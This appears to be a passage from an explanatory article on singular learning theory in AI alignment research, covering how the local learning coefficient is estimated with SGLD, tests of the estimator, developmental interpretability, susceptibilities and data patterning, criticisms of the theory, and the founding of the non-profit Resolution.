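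exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

with β = 1/log n, and the estimate is WBIC with its terms rearranged:

LLC estimate = nβ × (mean of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*))

Suppose n = 1000, the mean loss of the draws is 0.510 and the loss at w* is 0.500. Then nβ is 144.8 and the estimate is about 1.45, the value for a regular model with 2.9 parameters. Multiplying by nβ also amplifies errors. An error of 0.001 in either loss changes this estimate by 0.14, and with a million data points it would change the estimate by 72.

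The theory does not fully cover this estimator. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian pull gives the same coefficient as the ball under suitable conditions on γ. Their definition also requires w* to be a local minimum of the expected loss, but in practice w* comes from training on the same finite data that the estimate uses.

They draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The chain starts at w* and repeats the update

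w ← w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε · noise

where L_m is the average loss on a random batch of m data points and the noise is standard normal for every weight. The gradient of L_m pushes the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to w*, and the noise keeps them moving. With small steps and exact gradients, the chain would visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the density above. One records the batch loss at each step, discards the early part of the chain, averages the rest and applies the formula. Because the gradient uses only a batch, a step costs about as much as an ordinary training step. Traditional samplers compute gradients on the full data set, and many also reject some proposed steps to correct numerical errors. SGLD does neither, so it has no guarantee of unbiased sampling.

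### Choosing the settings

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, consider the step size ε the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the numbers overflow. As a check, they calculate how often the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler with a rejection step, would have accepted the same moves, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. A lower rate calls for a smaller step size. Their paper and the one by Lau and colleagues both print the opposite advice, apparently by mistake, since larger steps increase the numerical error.

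The chain should run until the recorded loss is flat. A slow upward slope can mean the estimate is still much too low. In their tests on networks with known values, Furman and Lau used up to 50,000 steps and kept only the last 10 per cent of each chain. Larger models need smaller steps and so longer chains, so settings tuned on a small model do not carry over.

The localization strength γ has to be large enough to keep the chain near w* but small enough for the loss to determine where it goes. For example, a single weight with the loss ½w² has a true coefficient of 1/2, and a perfect sampler would return ½ · nβ/(nβ + γ). With n = 1000 and β = 1/log n, this is 0.497 for γ = 1, 0.468 for γ = 10, and 0.007 for γ = 10,000. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10.

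Raising β also keeps the chain close to w*. If β is too low, the chain may cross into another basin, and the estimate is no longer local. According to Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, raising β reduces the bias from multiplicity, which is about (m−1)/log(nβ), but the chain moves less and the estimate becomes noisier. They suggest estimating at several temperatures, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating the line to 1/log(nβ) = 0.

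Published settings vary widely. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses γ = 10,000, β = 1 and a chain of 500 steps. Repeated runs differed by less than 5 per cent, but this only shows that sampling noise was low, because a strong pull towards w* makes results repeatable whether or not they are accurate. When Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained network with different values of γ and ε, the results varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that exact comparisons with theoretical values are difficult, and that estimates from different networks are comparable only if the sampler settings are the same.

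A negative estimate is the clearest sign of trouble, because it means that the draws had a lower average loss than w*. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) attributes negative estimates to a w* that is not a true minimum, which is common because training rarely ends exactly at one. That study used the No-U-Turn Sampler, so the problem is not limited to SGLD. Lau and colleagues add that a chain can move to a region of lower loss even if w* is a local minimum. Smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ can remove the negative value, but each can also stop the chain from exploring enough. It is better to train further first, if possible, and then lower the step size while lengthening the chain.

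### Tests against exact values

Furman and Lau tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn without any nonlinear step. These networks compute only linear functions, but their losses have complicated singularities. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. The product model abx is the smallest interesting case, with two layers of width one.

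The test networks had random depths, widths and ranks, and from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. There were 54 to 100 networks at each size, each with up to a million synthetic data points. On logarithmic axes, the estimates follow the exact values over the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by training, but errors of 10 or 20 per cent can be hard to see on such axes. Furman and Lau also tuned the sampler once for each size rather than for each network, and some chains diverged.

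They also compared SGLD with MALA on a small ReLU network, for which no exact value is known. The two samplers gave nearly the same estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. In another test, they rescaled neighbouring layers of a ReLU network without changing its output. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, as the theory requires. But they had set each layer's step size by hand to compensate for the rescaling, so an untuned sampler might not pass this test.

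Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all the best parameters, but Furman and Lau compared it with the estimated LLC at a randomly chosen one. The formula therefore gave only a lower bound on the LLC they were estimating. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing weights whose LLC is known. Some were the most degenerate points, where the LLC equals the global coefficient, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical points, for which the exact calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters.

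Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD was accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks with 10 million parameters, the step sizes that brought its average error close to zero also made many chains diverge. The best sampler overall was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradient. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by LLC more reliably, although it overestimated the LLC at typical points for reasons they could not explain. If the step size was too large, it usually failed in an obvious way, with overflows or values far above the theoretical maximum of d/2, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. Preconditioned SGLD is a sensible default for new work, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret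 Landscape* already uses it.

No one has proved that any of these samplers converges in such models. Existing convergence proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly, and a long step can send the chain further and further out. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the accuracy of the local estimates as an unexplained empirical fact.

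Deep linear networks are also an easier case than other networks. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises (the codimension of the set of minima). In other models the LLC can be smaller. For y = (a² + b²)x + noise, this count would give 1, but the true value is 1/2. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose calibrating samplers on their exact LLC values for two-parameter models, which could cover singularities of this kind.

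Exact values of the LLC are not available for large language models, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check on the estimates. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with a small LLC has a large region of nearly optimal weights, so it should tolerate coarser rounding of those weights. The researchers rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, then compared the number of allowed values at that point with the estimated LLC. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with R² around 0.98, although the fits exclude some checkpoints. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the models. But a linear fit would be just as good if every estimate were too low by the same factor, and Urdshals and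 colleagues expect a gap between the estimated and true values.

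## How Watanabe's work reached alignment research and what was done with it

The LLC estimator came from a small group at the University of Melbourne. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer there, had worked on string theory and linear logic before the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws convinced him that deep learning might have real scientific content. He looked for a way to study it using the mathematics he knew, and opened Watanabe's 2009 book. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, he recalls thinking that geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics and putting the book away. He later came back to it but was still "extremely pessimistic" about estimating λ in networks with a hundred million parameters, though his colleague Susan Wei and his student Edmund Lau went ahead and tried SGLD.

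### From the grey book to a research agenda

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then asked Murfet whether SLT could say anything about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Murfet at first said no, because the alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician seemed far from statistical learning theory. He reconsidered after reading more about the problem, and because he expected simple scaling to keep improving AI. By mid-2023 he had outlined an analogy with developmental biology. SLT describes Bayesian learning as a series of jumps between different kinds of solution, and similar jumps during training might show how structure forms inside a network.

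Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students turned this into a research agenda called developmental interpretability. They hoped to detect dangerous capabilities or values as they formed, which might be easier than finding them in a finished model.

Liam Carroll wrote his explanatory sequence in preparation for a summit that ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of livestreamed tutorials and a week of research talks. Lin expected that understanding how a network builds up its knowledge would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress would probably require such breakthroughs. In October 2023 the non-profit Timaeus started work on the agenda with a grant of $142,000. Nobody yet knew how common such jumps were in the training of large networks.

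There is no published evidence that the Tokyo lectures played a part in this history, though someone in Melbourne may well have used the slides. Murfet names the 2009 book as his way into the subject. Timaeus's reading list includes Watanabe's two books and the 2022 survey, but not the lectures. Murfet said in 2024 that his group had been looking at SLT for three or four years, so it began at about the time of the 2021 lectures or earlier. The lectures and the alignment research are better described as separate developments from the 2009 book.

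### What the alignment researchers borrowed and what they added

Watanabe's free energy formula also holds for a single region of parameter space, with the lowest loss in that region and the region's own λ. The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy, and a switch from one region to another as the sample size n grows is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.52 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 30. Ignoring the smaller terms, the second region has the lower free energy once 0.02n exceeds 20 log n, at about n = 9,100. At n = 9,400 the odds in its favour are about 150 to 1.

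All of this was already in Watanabe's work. The alignment researchers added measurements of λ around individual checkpoints, the saved states of a network during training. They also measured λ for parts of a network, such as one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), by freezing all the other weights. In these experiments, training time replaces the number of data points. Murfet told AXRP that this substitution had no rigorous justification, but was a prediction one might make if the two kinds of learning are similar, and then test.

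### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They trained two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples. Each input was a series of pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, which changed with each input, and the network had to predict the next y.

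The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a stage boundary wherever it went flat. They then used other measurements to check what each network was doing in each stage. The language model went through five stages. In the first, it learned which words tend to follow others, and in the second, it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it formed the induction circuit, a group of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The regression model first learned to make the best guess it could without using the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialized in the kind of problem it had seen in training.

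Runs with other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, the LLC revealed stage boundaries that standard statistics based on second derivatives did not show clearly. But the experiments do not fully support the paper's title. Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, which they call preliminary evidence of a link. They did not test whether altering the degeneracy would change development. They also applied the estimator in the middle of training, when the weights are not at the minimum that the definition of the LLC requires.

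Murfet mentioned preliminary results in which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, appeared to go through similar stages. He guessed that large models learn so many things at once that most transitions affect only some of the weights and some of the data. If so, a single curve for the whole network would miss most of these transitions.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore looked at individual heads and individual words. They borrowed the idea of a susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the training data. Let φ be some quantity that depends on the weights, and let ΔL be the difference between the loss on the new data and the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior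 average of φ changes as the new data are mixed in, scaled by nβ. It equals

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

with the covariance taken over the original posterior. So nobody has to retrain the network on the changed data: the SGLD draws used for the LLC are enough.

For each head, φ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights changed. If the changes that raise the overall loss also tend to make a particular word less likely, χ is negative after subtracting the average over all words, and the head was probably helping to predict that word. If the same changes make the word more likely, χ is positive, and the head was probably suppressing it.

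The researchers used the same kind of 3-million-parameter language model, with eight heads in each of its two layers, and sampled 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each of their data sets. They then used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns in the table of susceptibilities. The first pattern, which separates the starts of words from their ends, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs. A third pattern matched, less clearly, the heads for closing brackets.

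Earlier work had identified these heads by removing them one at a time, so this was more a successful check of the method than a discovery. Without that knowledge, it would have been harder to tell that a pattern that accounted for 0.4 per cent of the variance was important. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the main limitation, and they needed a separate set of draws for every head.

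Two papers from January 2026 extended the method. *Towards Spectroscopy* grouped about 780,000 sets of susceptibilities from Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found hundreds of patterns in text. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet ran the method in reverse to choose training data that would produce a desired change in the network. That month, Timaeus also announced its extension of the free energy formula to reinforcement learning.

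### Changing a model through its data

Patterning is the part of this research with the most direct use in alignment. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which indirectly shapes a model's internal structure and how it generalizes. If that is right, a way to calculate which data to change would be valuable.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran the first practical test in *Patterning in Practice*, using a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are correct. The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark with an Easy part, where the better answer also has the fancier style, and a Hard part, where the worse answer does. They calculated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss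 on each part. They then inverted the resulting table with a pseudo-inverse to get a new weight for every pair, and trained the model again with those weights.

The table shows the per cent accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs. The second row is for a target with the three difficulty levels, and the third is for a target that also separates five subject categories.

| Training data | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
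|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The reward model gained 14.2 points on Hard but lost 14.0 on Easy. The loss was partly intended, since the target specified worse results on Easy, where a preference for style helps. The method worked as directed but did not make the reward model better overall. The finer target raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points, but the targets came from RM-Bench, and accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark used for validation, fell by 4.3 points.

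SteerRM, a competing method that needs no retraining, made almost the same trade-off on a different reward model, gaining 10.3 points on Hard and losing 5.5 on Easy. Patterning has two advantages that these scores do not measure. Wang and colleagues traced a collapse on one group of safety questions to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by experiment. The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a model from another family.

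### Does λ explain anything about trained networks?

The most discussed criticism of SLT in the alignment community came from Joar Skalse in November 2023. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize, because a low λ need not mean a simple function. The example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

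According to Skalse, a model given the single data point (1, 1) should learn x⁴, because x⁴ leaves more parameters free to vary and so has the lowest λ. The constant function f(x) = 1 is simpler and seems the natural guess.

The rules for sums and products of K show that this is not quite right. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ at either solution, so λ is 5/2 for both. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the model does favour x⁴, but only through the log log n term. Skalse's general point still holds, because how much of parameter space a function occupies depends on how the model is built, and simple functions are not guaranteed to occupy the most.

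Murfet accepted much of this. In the discussion below the post, he separated the question of how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do so on natural data. He thought SLT came close to answering the first, apart from some technical gaps, but was far from answering the second. He also agreed that some explanatory posts had misled readers, and said he valued SLT as a way to understand phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse called the polynomial "definitely pathological", thought that low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, and expected SLT to be useful for studying phase transitions. They still disagreed, mainly about how much it helps to reduce the question of generalization to a question about λ. Another reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, suggests that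 critics would be less surprised if they first set out what deep learning researchers want to know and what SLT currently covers.

Another objection is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. Skalse does not share this objection, because the two have behaved quite similarly in experiments. Others in the same discussion think the difference matters a great deal. For example, networks that learn modular addition sometimes memorize the answers even though a solution that generalizes exists. Hoogland and colleagues cite experiments with small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) in which Bayesian learning and gradient descent both went through rapid transitions that were visible in the LLC. These results are encouraging, but they come from toy models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls it a central open question whether the geometry predicts what gradient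 descent selects.

The LLC can also be used without settling this question. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the region around each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model. The LLC then describes how the loss responds when the weights are perturbed, which is meaningful however training reached them. This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it means giving up the prediction that training will tend towards solutions with low λ.

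Dmitry Vaintrob objected in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, even if training were perfectly Bayesian, the error of the large-n formulas could be enormous in a network with very many parameters and a realistic amount of data. Skalse had a related worry about ReLU networks, whose loss is not analytic. If the loss is a²b², which is analytic, the region of low loss widens towards the point where the two valleys cross, which draws the posterior there. If the loss is the smaller of |a| and |b|, which is not analytic, the valleys have the same width everywhere, so the posterior is not drawn to the crossing in this way.

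The most informative recent evidence comes from outside the Timaeus group. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B learns to match brackets. They first found the 26 components responsible by intervening on the network, without using geometry. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components (attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons) at all 154 published checkpoints.

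At the end of training, an LLC estimate ranked the components much as their causal importance did, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text with brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's total curvature followed changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was nearly the same, at 0.50, when Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the median importance of all components. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend shared by the whole model rather than changes specific to each component.

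They also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they confined the draws to a region where the predictions stayed the same, effects beyond ordinary quadratic curvature made up only about 0.03 per cent of the estimate in a typical case, so classical curvature calculations would have given almost the same answer as the LLC. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, the LLC revealed stages that curvature statistics did not. One task in one model is not enough to show whether curvature calculations would generally suffice, but anyone who uses the LLC in a large network should also calculate the curvature and check how far the sampler moves the weights.

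### Watanabe on alignment

Watanabe has also addressed alignment himself. RIKEN AIP (2024) lists a half-hour talk he gave on 20 March 2024, titled "Singular Learning Theory, Deep Learning, and AI Alignment". In his 2024 review for physicists, he cites the papers on developmental interpretability and writes that a theoretical foundation for alignment is now being built on algebraic learning theory. He names three problems caused by singularities that he thinks must be solved.

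A network's weights do not have a definite meaning, just as the data in the product model determine only ab and not a or b individually. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights whether the network has learned what its designer intended. Treating all equivalent settings as a single point does not help, because the resulting space generally has infinite dimension around a singularity.

The choice of prior is a problem for the same reason. Nobody can have a sensible prior belief about a weight that has no fixed meaning, which is one reason Watanabe treats the prior as part of the model.

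The last problem is phase transitions, which make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong. Researchers in developmental interpretability are more hopeful about these transitions and see them as signs that something new has formed. Both views can be right, but the hopeful one depends on detecting the transitions reliably, and there is still little evidence that this is possible in large networks. Watanabe does not think singular models should be avoided, since the hierarchical structure behind all three problems also lets networks approximate functions efficiently and generalize well.

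### Resolution

In June 2026, people from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute launched a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Its founders include the institute's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, Hoogland, van Wingerden, and Murfet, who gave up a tenured position to work on SLT for alignment. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want principled reasons to expect that it will be safe. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, and to automate much of the research with AI.

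SLT is one of several approaches that alignment researchers are trying. Others include scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), game theory, and methods for estimating the probability of rare failures. The founders say SLT might provide a way to tell when to intervene in training ("the knobs"), but not what behaviour to aim for ("the settings"). Patterning has the same limit, because someone still has to choose the target.

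According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will receive $108 million, and another $52 million if hiring and computing needs justify it. The total is more than a thousand times Timaeus's first grant, though it has to cover all of Resolution's research areas. The money will pay for researchers, AI-assisted reasoning and small to medium experiments, but not for large training runs. The founders think some or all of their bets may fail. They are staying independent of the AI companies partly because, if they find only obstacles, they can more easily say so loudly from outside.
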